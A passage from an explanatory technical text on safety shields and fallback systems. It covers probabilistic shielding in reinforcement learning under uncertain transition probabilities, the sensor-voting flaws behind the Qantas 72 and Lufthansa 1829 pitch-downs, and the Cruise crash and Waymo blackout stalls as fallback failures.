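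On the real arm, LUCID cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The team set its limits using 50 recorded runs, too few for conformal prediction to guarantee more than about 98% coverage. That guarantee is an average over conditions like those in the recordings, so it does not give the coverage for a particular surface, and it does not apply to a spatula more slippery than any the robot has used. The adversary can only exaggerate outcomes that the world model has learned to represent, so if no egg in the training data stuck to the spatula, LUCID will not account for sticking.

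## Shields computed from wrong transition probabilities

Some tasks can be described coarsely with a finite set of states, such as the cells of a map. A shield can then calculate the risk of every action without using a neural network to estimate danger, but it needs the probability of every possible outcome. Engineers usually have to guess or estimate these probabilities.

### How a shield computes risk

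The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probabilities P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state if the agent takes this action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

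risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · R(s′).

The sum runs over all possible next states, and R(s′) is the lowest risk that any behavior can achieve from s′. R is 1 in forbidden states. To find the other values, a program starts them at 0, replaces each R(s) with the smallest risk(s, a) among the actions available in s, and repeats this until the values stop changing.

The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action in a state is too risky by this standard, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

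Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in a grid world where an agent could slip off its path into lava. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent rarely did. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it kept slipping into lava throughout training. Their software generates the shield's model directly from the simulated world, so the model's transition probabilities matched the simulation's exactly.

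Suppose a robot can take a shortcut along a ledge that is 100 steps long and has no exits. In the shield's model, each step carries a 0.001 risk of falling. The risk over the whole crossing is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so a shield with a 10% threshold permits it. If the real risk per step is 0.005, the robot has a 39% chance of falling. A successful trial run would not reveal the error, because the robot would still get across 61% of the time at the higher risk.

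Even with correct probabilities, the risk over a whole run can exceed a threshold of this kind. If the robot could leave the ledge at any point, the risk of each step would be only 0.1%. A shield with a 1% threshold would permit every step, but the total risk over 100 steps would be 9.5%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that shields that assess each action separately give no guarantee for the run as a whole. These shields include the early design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), which blocks an action if it adds too much risk compared with the safest alternative.

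Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield in their framework can limit the total risk and still allow every safe behavior. Suppose chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability, each side offers one fatal action, and the permitted total risk is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action only on the left or only on the right stays within the limit, but one that would take it on both sides always dies. Because the shield observes only the side the agent has reached, it has to rule out at least one of the two acceptable behaviors.

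### Shielding over a set of probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address both the wrong probabilities and the accumulating risk. They use a robust MDP, which has a set of possible probabilities for each action instead of a single value. An imagined adversary picks the worst values from the set, much as the disturbance does in the reachability game. The lowest achievable risk then becomes

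β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over P in the set of Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′) ].

If the set for the ledge allows anything from 0.0005 to 0.005 per step, the shield calculates with 0.005 and blocks the crossing.

To limit the total risk, the shield keeps a budget that starts at the risk permitted for the whole run. With every action, the agent also chooses how much budget each possible next state would receive. The shield accepts the choice only if the expected budget after the step, under the worst-case probabilities, is no larger than the current budget. No state may receive less than its β.

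In the left-or-right example, the agent starts with a budget of 50%. It can assign 100% to the left side and nothing to the right, or the reverse, so both acceptable behaviors are available. But it must commit to one before chance decides the side. The impossibility result does not apply here because it concerns shields in Heck and colleagues' framework, which receive no such commitment.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound and optimal. Soundness means that any behavior the shield permits stays within the risk limit, whichever probabilities in the set are the true ones. Optimality means that for any behavior that is safe in this sense, the shield permits one that earns the same reward, or almost the same if β is only approximate. The soundness theorem no longer applies if the true probability lies outside the set. When the set is very wide, few behaviors are safe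 under all its values, so even an optimal shield blocks nearly everything.

The team obtained the set from samples. For each transition, they calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. They divided an error allowance of 5% among the transitions, so that they could be at least 95% confident that every interval contains the true probability.

Sampling cannot prove that an unobserved transition is impossible. The method therefore assumes either that engineers know which transitions exist, or that every existing transition has at least a known minimum probability. A fall rarer than this minimum could be missing from the model.

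The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and the video game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built, and the agents earned more reward as the intervals narrowed. In a version of Pacman with slippery movement, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Agents with ordinary shields, which treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes.

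Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and a single failure in 15 is 6.7%. That is too few episodes to check the strictest requirement, a 1% limit, so the case for the robust shields depends more on the theorem than on the measured rates.

### What the data cost

The ledge shows how many samples a small risk requires. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple confidence interval for a probability estimated from n independent samples. At 95% confidence, its half-width is

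√(ln 40 / 2n).

With 1,000 samples, the interval's half-width is 0.043. Even if the robot never slipped in those 1,000 steps, the interval would still include a risk of 0.043 per step, and at that risk a crossing would almost certainly fail. Narrowing the interval to ±0.001 would take about 1.8 million samples.

Clopper-Pearson intervals are much better for rare events. If the true risk is p, the chance of n samples without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when p is larger than roughly 3/n, so about 3,000 samples without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001.

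That figure applies to a single transition. If a model has 10,000 uncertain transitions that share the 5% error allowance, each needs about 12,900 failure-free samples. To be likely to pass, the robot must also be considerably safer than the limit. A robot with a true risk of exactly 0.001 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps without a failure, compared with about 74% for a robot with a true risk of 0.0001.

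The robot has to walk on the ledge to produce these samples. If the risk of falling is 0.005 per step, 3,000 steps lead to about 15 falls. A simulator, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used, avoids these falls, but the confidence interval then applies to the simulator, not the plant.

The data can also come from existing recordings. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from a fixed dataset, with the possible transitions and the unsafe states known in advance. But someone had to collect that dataset, and recordings of careful operation probably contain few steps near an edge.

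### Learning the probabilities during operation

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the agent collect the data while it learns its task. The program counts the outcome of every action and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows actions that leave at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action meets that threshold, it allows every action within one percentage point of the safest.

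They compared three ways to estimate the probabilities:

- MAP uses a single value, close to the observed frequency.
- PAC adds a Hoeffding interval around that value. It is the only one with a statistical guarantee for a limited amount of data.
- LUI starts from an assumed interval and adjusts both ends as data arrive. It has no such guarantee but needs less data.

A robust shield is computed from the worst value in each transition-probability interval, and an optimistic shield from the best.

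The five simulated environments had between 202 and 2,000 states. In one, an aircraft had to keep its distance from another plane that changed altitude at random. In the others, the agent had to get past a predator, avoid sinkholes, choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, or visit checkpoints near a gravity well.

In most of these environments, the default version, a robust shield with LUI, led to about as many violations during training as an oracle shield, which uses the true probabilities. In the gravity environment, 3.9% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 4.5% for the oracle and 99.2% without a shield.

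The results were worse in the aircraft environment, where the default version's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The other plane's random movements take more data to learn than a fixed obstacle, so usually no action met the shield's 95% requirement. Robust estimates could also reduce safety, because states that the agent rarely visits have wide intervals and look dangerous. The shield can therefore keep the agent on a mediocre route it knows when a safer one is available.

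Before the first update, the shield has no data. A robust shield then treats nearly every action as unsafe and relies on a rule that compares the actions only with each other. Where they all look equally bad, the rule allows all of them. An optimistic shield starts by classifying almost every action as safe. With either shield, the agent may get little protection in its first 1,000 episodes, when it has also learned least about its task.

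Updating more often did not reliably help. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Predator | Sinkholes | Two roads | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 7.8% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
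| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |

The perfect score on the two roads depended on the shield's horizon. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road. With 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe.

By design, the agent also ignored the shield in 5% of its steps and picked a random action from the full list, including blocked ones. Without this exception, it stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in the predator and gravity environments. A shield that blocks an action for lack of data also prevents the agent from collecting that data. The exception solves this problem but exposes the agent to some of the danger that the shield is meant to prevent.

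### When a logical assumption is wrong

Some shields use a model that lists only what the environment can and cannot do, without probabilities. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, write such models in a logical format called GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1). A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system will satisfy these guarantees". A program uses the specification to compute all the states in which the system can still keep its guarantees, and the shield keeps the agent in those states.

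The first example is a pump in a mine. The guarantees require the pump to run after the water gets high and to stay off after methane appears, because the pump could ignite the gas. One assumption is that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the guarantees contradict each other and the shield's behavior is undefined.

An assumption monitor checks every step against the specification. When it finds a violation, it pauses the agent and starts a repair:

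1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened.
2. A second program checks whether the system can still keep all its guarantees.
3. If it cannot, the second program produces an example of how the environment could force a failure, and the first program weakens the guarantees until no such example remains.
4. The second program computes a new shield from the result.

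The repaired specification for the mine requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the original assumption held, and tested them in one where it could fail. The agent with the repairing shield kept the repaired guarantees in every test run. An agent with a fixed shield, which let any action through when the guarantees conflicted, failed in every run. Two standard methods that train an agent to respect constraints without a shield succeeded in about 1% of runs.

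A perfect score here means compliance with weaker rules. The repair makes the specification consistent again by giving up some protection against flooding, because an explosion is judged to be worse. If high water and methane occur together, the pump stays off and the water can keep rising.

The second example is the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. In the test, oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached 48 of 64 units. The repair kept the oxygen guarantee and dropped the requirement to reach divers at certain depths. The submarine then never ran out of oxygen, while a fixed shield based on the original oxygen rate failed in every run. A shield built in advance for the faster rate was equally safe and earned more reward, 75.6 points compared with 58.8 for the repair.

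The fault happened while the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface from any depth. The maximum depth is 92 and the submarine rises 4 units per step, so it needs at most 23 steps to surface. At the faster rate of oxygen use, this takes 46 units, and it had 48. If the change had come at 40 units, the original shield could already have allowed the submarine to go too deep to return, and repairing the specification would not have helped.

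The repair log also lists the violated assumption as a rule that a variable named "faster_rate" stays false. The designers had therefore already included a variable for this change in the model. A repair can rewrite rules about variables in the specification, but a hazard that none of those variables describes would go undetected.

Some assumptions cannot be checked during operation. To guarantee that high water eventually clears, the designers had to assume that methane eventually disappears for two steps in a row. The methane might still disappear no matter how long it has lasted, so the monitor can only issue a warning. Georgescu and colleagues also note that repairs can become slow for large specifications. This delay matters more for a moving vehicle, which usually cannot pause during a repair as a game can.

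### States, changes and observations

All the evidence for these shields comes from simulations, where the designers choose the states and can read them exactly from the software. On a real machine, the list of states may omit something important. Suppose the ledge is wet one day in ten, with a risk of 0.01 per step when wet and 0.001 when dry, but the model has no variable for wetness. With enough data, the estimate settles at the average of 0.0019, which implies a 17% risk for the crossing. The risk on a wet day is 63%, and collecting more data would only narrow the interval around 0.0019.

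The environment may also change, though Brorholt and colleagues explicitly assume that it doesn't. If a robot has taken 10,000 steps without a fall and the risk per step then rises to 0.005, another 1,000 steps bring about five falls. The combined rate is then five falls in 11,000 steps, or 0.00045, one eleventh of the current risk. A robust MDP allows the probabilities to vary from step to step, but only within its set, and a set learned from old data is only wide enough to cover the sampling error. In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues note that after a significant change, a shield cannot guarantee safety until its model is up to date. The adaptive filters for cars had the same problem on ice.

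Finally, a shield can use a wrong estimate of the agent's state, as the Segway's filter did. The agents in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) act on a single estimate of their state, which can be wrong. If a shield looks up the wrong cell of the map, it applies the wrong list of permitted actions, even if its transition probabilities are accurate.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) replaces the single estimate with a belief, which assigns each state a probability based on past actions and observations. It then adds up the probabilities of the states in which an ordinary shield would permit the action. If the robot is in the middle of a corridor with 70% probability and at the edge of a stairwell with 30%, and stepping forward is safe only in the corridor, the action scores 0.7. However, the method again requires known transition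 probabilities to derive the ordinary shield from a certified set of safe states.

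## An airliner whose flight computers believed a faulty sensor

A safety filter with a wrong state estimate can permit a dangerous action or override a safe one. The second failure occurred on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, on 7 October 2008. The aircraft was cruising from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 ft, in clear and smooth air, when its flight computers pushed the nose down. The movement threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 of these injuries were serious.

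After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the pitch-down to false readings from one of the aircraft's three sensor units, combined with a flaw in how the flight computers processed them (*In-flight upset*, 2011). The other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

### How the protection overrides the pilot

On an A330, computers read the pilot's sidestick and move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. There is no mechanical link between the stick and the elevators. In their usual mode, called normal law, the computers also keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, a set of limits on quantities such as speed, bank and pitch. This envelope protection is a safety filter, and the pilot or autopilot is the performance controller.

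One of the limits applies to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The computers therefore lower the nose when the measured angle exceeds a threshold. They do this even if the pilot is pulling back on the stick, because pulling back can itself cause a stall.

Two flight-control functions pushed the nose down on Flight 72. High angle-of-attack protection, which guards against a stall, could move the elevators by up to 4° in those conditions. Anti pitch-up compensation, which counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to raise its nose further at high speed and a high angle of attack, could add up to 6°. Airbus's simulations showed that the recorded 10° elevator movement was the sum of the two. The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but it had no effect for about 1.8 s. The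 nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 ft before it began to climb back.

### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Each of the three units had its own angle-of-attack sensor. For most measurements, the flight computers used the median of the three values, so a single outlier had no effect. They treated the angle of attack differently because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both sensors on the right can be wrong in the same way, and the median then comes from one of them.

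Airbus therefore used the average of values 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

1. The computers compare all three values 25 times a second.
2. If value 1 or 2 is too far from the median, they ignore the current readings and use the last valid result for 1.2 s.
3. If any value stays too far from the median for more than 1 s, they reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Value 3 replaces value 1 or 2 if necessary.
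4. After the 1.2 s, they accept the next average without comparing it with the third value or limiting how far it can jump.
5. They then return to the normal average, which can change only gradually.

A single short spike ended before step 4. A lasting error led to rejection after 1 s, just before the remembered value expired at 1.2 s. But if a spike ended within 1 s and another was present at 1.2 s, the second one passed through.

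Unit 1 produced such a pair of spikes, probably because its processor was labelling values of one measurement as another. The table traces the simulation that reproduced the first pitch-down.

| Time since the first spike began | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (remembered) |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (remembered) |
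| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 s, second spike over | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The limit on how fast the value can change normally weakens a false reading. Here it slowed the return to the correct value, so the command continued after the spike ended. A larger error would have done less harm, because a spike above 57.7° would have raised the average above 30°, the point at which the computers switch to alternate law, a reduced mode without high angle-of-attack protection.

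The A330 had three primary flight computers, but all of them used the same algorithm and received the same false readings. Airbus had separate teams write the software for the two channels of each computer, so that one programming mistake would not affect both. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw.

The two channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so their calculations differed during the pitch-down, and the first computer handed control of the elevators to the second. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, another series of spikes caused a second. The accumulated faults then put the system into alternate law, which left only the 6° compensation active. The nose dropped to about 3.5° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 400 ft. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 47 minutes later.

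### An accident within the permitted rate

European certification rules set a maximum rate for each kind of failure according to its consequences. A catastrophic failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, must occur less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). A hazardous failure, which could seriously injure or kill a small proportion of the people on board, may occur up to once in 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

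Airbus had considered that a false angle of attack could cause a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, and had classified this as hazardous. The ATSB agreed with the classification. The command on Flight 72 was close to the largest that the two functions could produce, and they were restricted or inactive near the ground. Flight 72 was also the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the limit.

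The system therefore met its standard and still injured at least 119 people. At the highest permitted rate, nearly three such accidents would be expected in 28 million hours. The standard limits how often passengers get hurt this way across a whole fleet, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that any particular flight will be safe.

One accident is also too few to establish the rate. With one event in 28 million hours, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence, which is above the limit.

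Before the aircraft entered service, Airbus had to estimate the risk by calculation. Its safety assessment identified only one way for false readings to cause this pitch-down, two units being wrong at the same time, and put the probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. It omitted the case of a single unit producing repeated spikes. If the total risk had been below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of even one such event in 28 million hours would have been less than 3%.

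The manufacturer of the sensor unit had not listed repeated spikes among the ways the unit could fail. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. On a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong together, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to solve this problem, and the flaw entered the design at this late stage, in a new version that included the 1.2 s memory. Airbus tested that version against the problem from the test flight and other known cases.

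According to the ATSB, engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking how the algorithm handled every type of input in each of its modes, especially when it switched modes. Such a check would be difficult for a whole flight control system but more practical for a small change like this one.

Successful flights did not reveal the flaw either. The same sensor unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft on 12 September 2006. For about 30 minutes the crew received false stall warnings, a sign of angle-of-attack spikes, but the aircraft flew normally. The warnings stopped when the crew switched off the unit's air data. Maintenance staff tested the unit, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. On Flight 72 too, the algorithm filtered out almost all the spikes. Whether the algorithm was safe depended on when the spikes occurred, and nobody had identified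 their timing as important.

### Two sensors frozen at similar angles

Comparing three sensors can also fail even when the timing is correct. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829 left Bilbao for Munich in the rain with 109 passengers. The aircraft was an Airbus A321, part of the A320 family, whose algorithm had no 1.2 s memory. During the climb, sensor 1 stuck at 4.2°, and sensor 2 stuck at 4.6° a minute later, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

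The two frozen sensors agreed with each other, so the flight control system treated the third as faulty and rejected its unit. Neither frozen reading was unusual in itself. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the angle at which the protection acts also becomes smaller. As the A321 climbed and its Mach number rose, this threshold fell to the frozen readings.

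Near 31,000 ft the aircraft began to descend. The crew needed about a minute to stop the descent, near 27,000 ft, according to the interim report by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU). They had to pull back hard on the stick and keep pulling because the protection kept commanding the nose down. On Flight 72, the command had ended soon after the spike did. Here it continued because the frozen sensor kept giving the same reading even after the nose had gone down.

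The crew switched off the air data from unit 2 only later, after consulting maintenance staff. The flight control system had already rejected unit 3, so it changed to alternate law and the protection switched off, as the investigators explain in a passage quoted in *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. The crew could then re-engage the autopilot, and they landed safely in Munich. They did not have to find the correct sensor to end the protection, and the only unit that the system had not excluded, unit 1, also had a frozen sensor.

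Airbus had considered this combination, two units wrong at once, very improbable for the A330, though it had identified it earlier for the A320. Such estimates depend heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose each sensor freezes once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, two of the three sensors freeze in the same hour with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If one freeze in a hundred also affects a second sensor, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Failures that share a cause are called common-cause faults, and a vote between identical sensors gives little protection against them.

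Blocked sensors can also keep the protection from acting when it is needed. On 27 November 2008, an A320 stalled and crashed near Perpignan, France, during low-speed checks, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that ice had blocked its angle-of-attack sensors without the crew's knowledge. Sensors 1 and 2 had stopped at almost identical values, according to the French investigators' account in Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*. The sensors could no longer register the rising angle of attack as the aircraft slowed.

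### Better checks, less authority or an off switch

After Flight 72, Airbus removed the 1.2 s memory and added a check that rejects a unit if its angle-of-attack reading oscillates. These changes also cover spikes with other timing, but they would not have detected the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight, because their readings were steady.

Comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, an alternative the ATSB mentions, might have detected the frozen readings. In steady level flight the two angles are nearly the same, so an angle-of-attack reading that stays fixed while the pitch changes is suspicious. But the check would need a wide tolerance for gusts and maneuvers, and the frozen readings may have been only a few degrees off, so it might have missed them. Each added check can also introduce a design error, as the redesign after the 1991 test flight did.

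Sensors of a different type would be less likely to freeze together. They would also disagree more often when nothing was wrong, as the left and right sensors do in a sideslip, so the computers would have to tolerate larger differences or reject more healthy sensors. The electronics must be independent too. On Flight 72, unit 1 corrupted its pitch data along with its air data because both passed through the same processor. A fixed margin for measurement error protected the Segway, but it could not replace independent sensors here because a protection that allowed for an error of 48° would be useless.

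Another option is to limit what the protection can do, as the A330 already did in some conditions. Below 500 ft, high angle-of-attack protection acted only after the reading had exceeded the threshold for 2 s, and the anti pitch-up compensation worked only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear retracted. In Airbus's simulations of a false command just above 500 ft, the aircraft lost less than 100 ft of altitude even if the crew did nothing.

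Requiring the same 2 s delay for both functions at cruising altitude would have prevented the first pitch-down on Flight 72, because the false value stayed above the threshold for only about 1.8 s. But the delay would also give a real stall two more seconds to develop, and it would not have helped the Lufthansa crew, whose sensors had been stuck for several minutes.

The crew can also switch the faulty unit off, if they know which one it is. On Flight 72, they had two minutes between the first false data and the pitch-down. Their screen showed a rapidly changing list of faults, but no instruction to switch off unit 1's air data. The pitch-down itself was over too quickly for any switch to help.

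A week later, Airbus issued a procedure that told crews to switch off the affected unit when a particular fault message appeared. On 27 December 2008, a unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way, and the crew switched off its air data after 28 s. This showed that crews could apply the procedure quickly, but it did not test the algorithm, because the flight recorder showed no angle-of-attack spikes in that time. *German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors In Pamplona Dive* (2015) reports that, after the Lufthansa incident, Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency again told pilots how to respond.

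A crew that switches off the protection won't have it if they later approach a real stall. They may also switch off the wrong unit, particularly when two faulty sensors agree and make the healthy one look faulty. With automatic deactivation, the crew doesn't have to diagnose the fault, but the computers must first detect that something is wrong. On Flight 72, the computers switched to alternate law only during the second pitch-down.

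## Robotaxis whose fallback caused harm or blocked the road

Unlike an airliner in flight, a robotaxi can stop, so its fallback usually ends in a standstill, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading because SAE J3016, the document that defines the term, does not require the remaining risk to be the lowest achievable. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

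It doesn't set a minimum standard for the stop either. Smith has argued for years that it should, as he writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably place it at level 3 of driving automation, which relies on a person to take over, rather than the level 4 that robotaxi companies claim.

Neither Cruise nor Waymo, the two companies whose fallbacks failed in San Francisco, has published a mathematical certificate for its fallback. Both had permits from California regulators to carry passengers without a driver. Outsiders have to use filings, investigation reports and the cars' behavior to infer the assumptions behind the fallbacks.

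### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

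Koopman assembled the timeline below from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the consultancy Exponent. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
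| −0.3 s | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Its left front wheel spins |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff are connected to its video and audio |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode |
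| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to its final stop |

According to Exponent, the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian entirely by braking at −0.78 s. The performance controller failed by not braking then. The fallback's failure began at 1.83 s, 0.05 s after the car had stopped, when the car pulled toward the side of the road with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), and Koopman has no doubt that this made her injuries much worse.

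### The right maneuver for a different collision

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule the car followed. After a collision, one subsystem determines whether the car pulls over out of traffic or stays put, based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The inputs to this choice were wrong. The subsystem registered a side impact, although the car had hit the pedestrian with its front bumper. The software had also lost track of her, partly because the car's own body hid her from the lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. A map error also contributed to the decision to move.

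Given those inputs, the fallback worked as its designers intended, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The rule itself was still partly to blame, because the car braked for an unidentified object in case it was a person, then drove on a moment later without establishing where the object had gone. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. Under Koopman's rule, losing track of the object would have been enough to keep the car in place, even though it had misidentified the type of impact.

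The software limited the harm by checking the car's motion against what its wheels should have produced. The pedestrian's body resisted the car, so the left front wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph while the car moved much more slowly. The software treated this as a loss of the ability to move accurately and brought the car gradually to a halt. Without this check, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked as an assumption monitor and did not need to identify a person. But it did not react until four seconds after the car started to move, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

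### The recall and the case for waiting

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems on 2 November 2023. It updated the collision subsystem and said that a car with the new version would have stayed put on 2 October. That subsystem both classifies the collision and chooses the response, and it is unclear from Cruise's description whether the update improved the classification or made the response rule more cautious. Better classification would help with this kind of crash, while a more cautious rule would also cover crashes nobody had anticipated.

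Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A larger fleet would have such collisions more often. Waymo's cars, which run different software, drove more than four million miles a week in early 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). At four million miles a week, a defect with Cruise's estimated rate would cause such a collision once every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

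Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over. They would probably have kept it where it was, because one account quoted in the Quinn Emanuel report describes a pedestrian "flung onto hood" and audible bumps. When firefighters and police arrived eight minutes later, they asked for the car to be kept still so that they could free the pedestrian.

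A car that always stays put after a minor scrape can also block a lane, delay an ambulance or get hit from behind. San Francisco had already criticized Cruise for stranded cars blocking its streets, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the decision to pull over so quickly. The proposal is therefore limited to a short wait after a detected collision, and it depends on someone being available to answer.

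### The San Francisco blackout

That assumption failed for Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits until it gets an answer.

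This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that "over 1500 robotaxis" stalled, but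 this figure probably counts stops instead of cars.

A few badly placed cars can do serious harm. SFCTA's summary of a March 2026 city hearing lists at least three Waymo cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative had told the state commission in January of a "small number of instances". At the city hearing, the company declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

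Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests to its remote staff, though outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' cellular connection to those staff. More staff would help with a surge but not with a lost connection.

### When many cars need help at once

Waiting at a dark traffic light is a sensible precaution for a single car if a remote worker answers its request for help within seconds. A small staff can answer that quickly as long as cars need help at unrelated times. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

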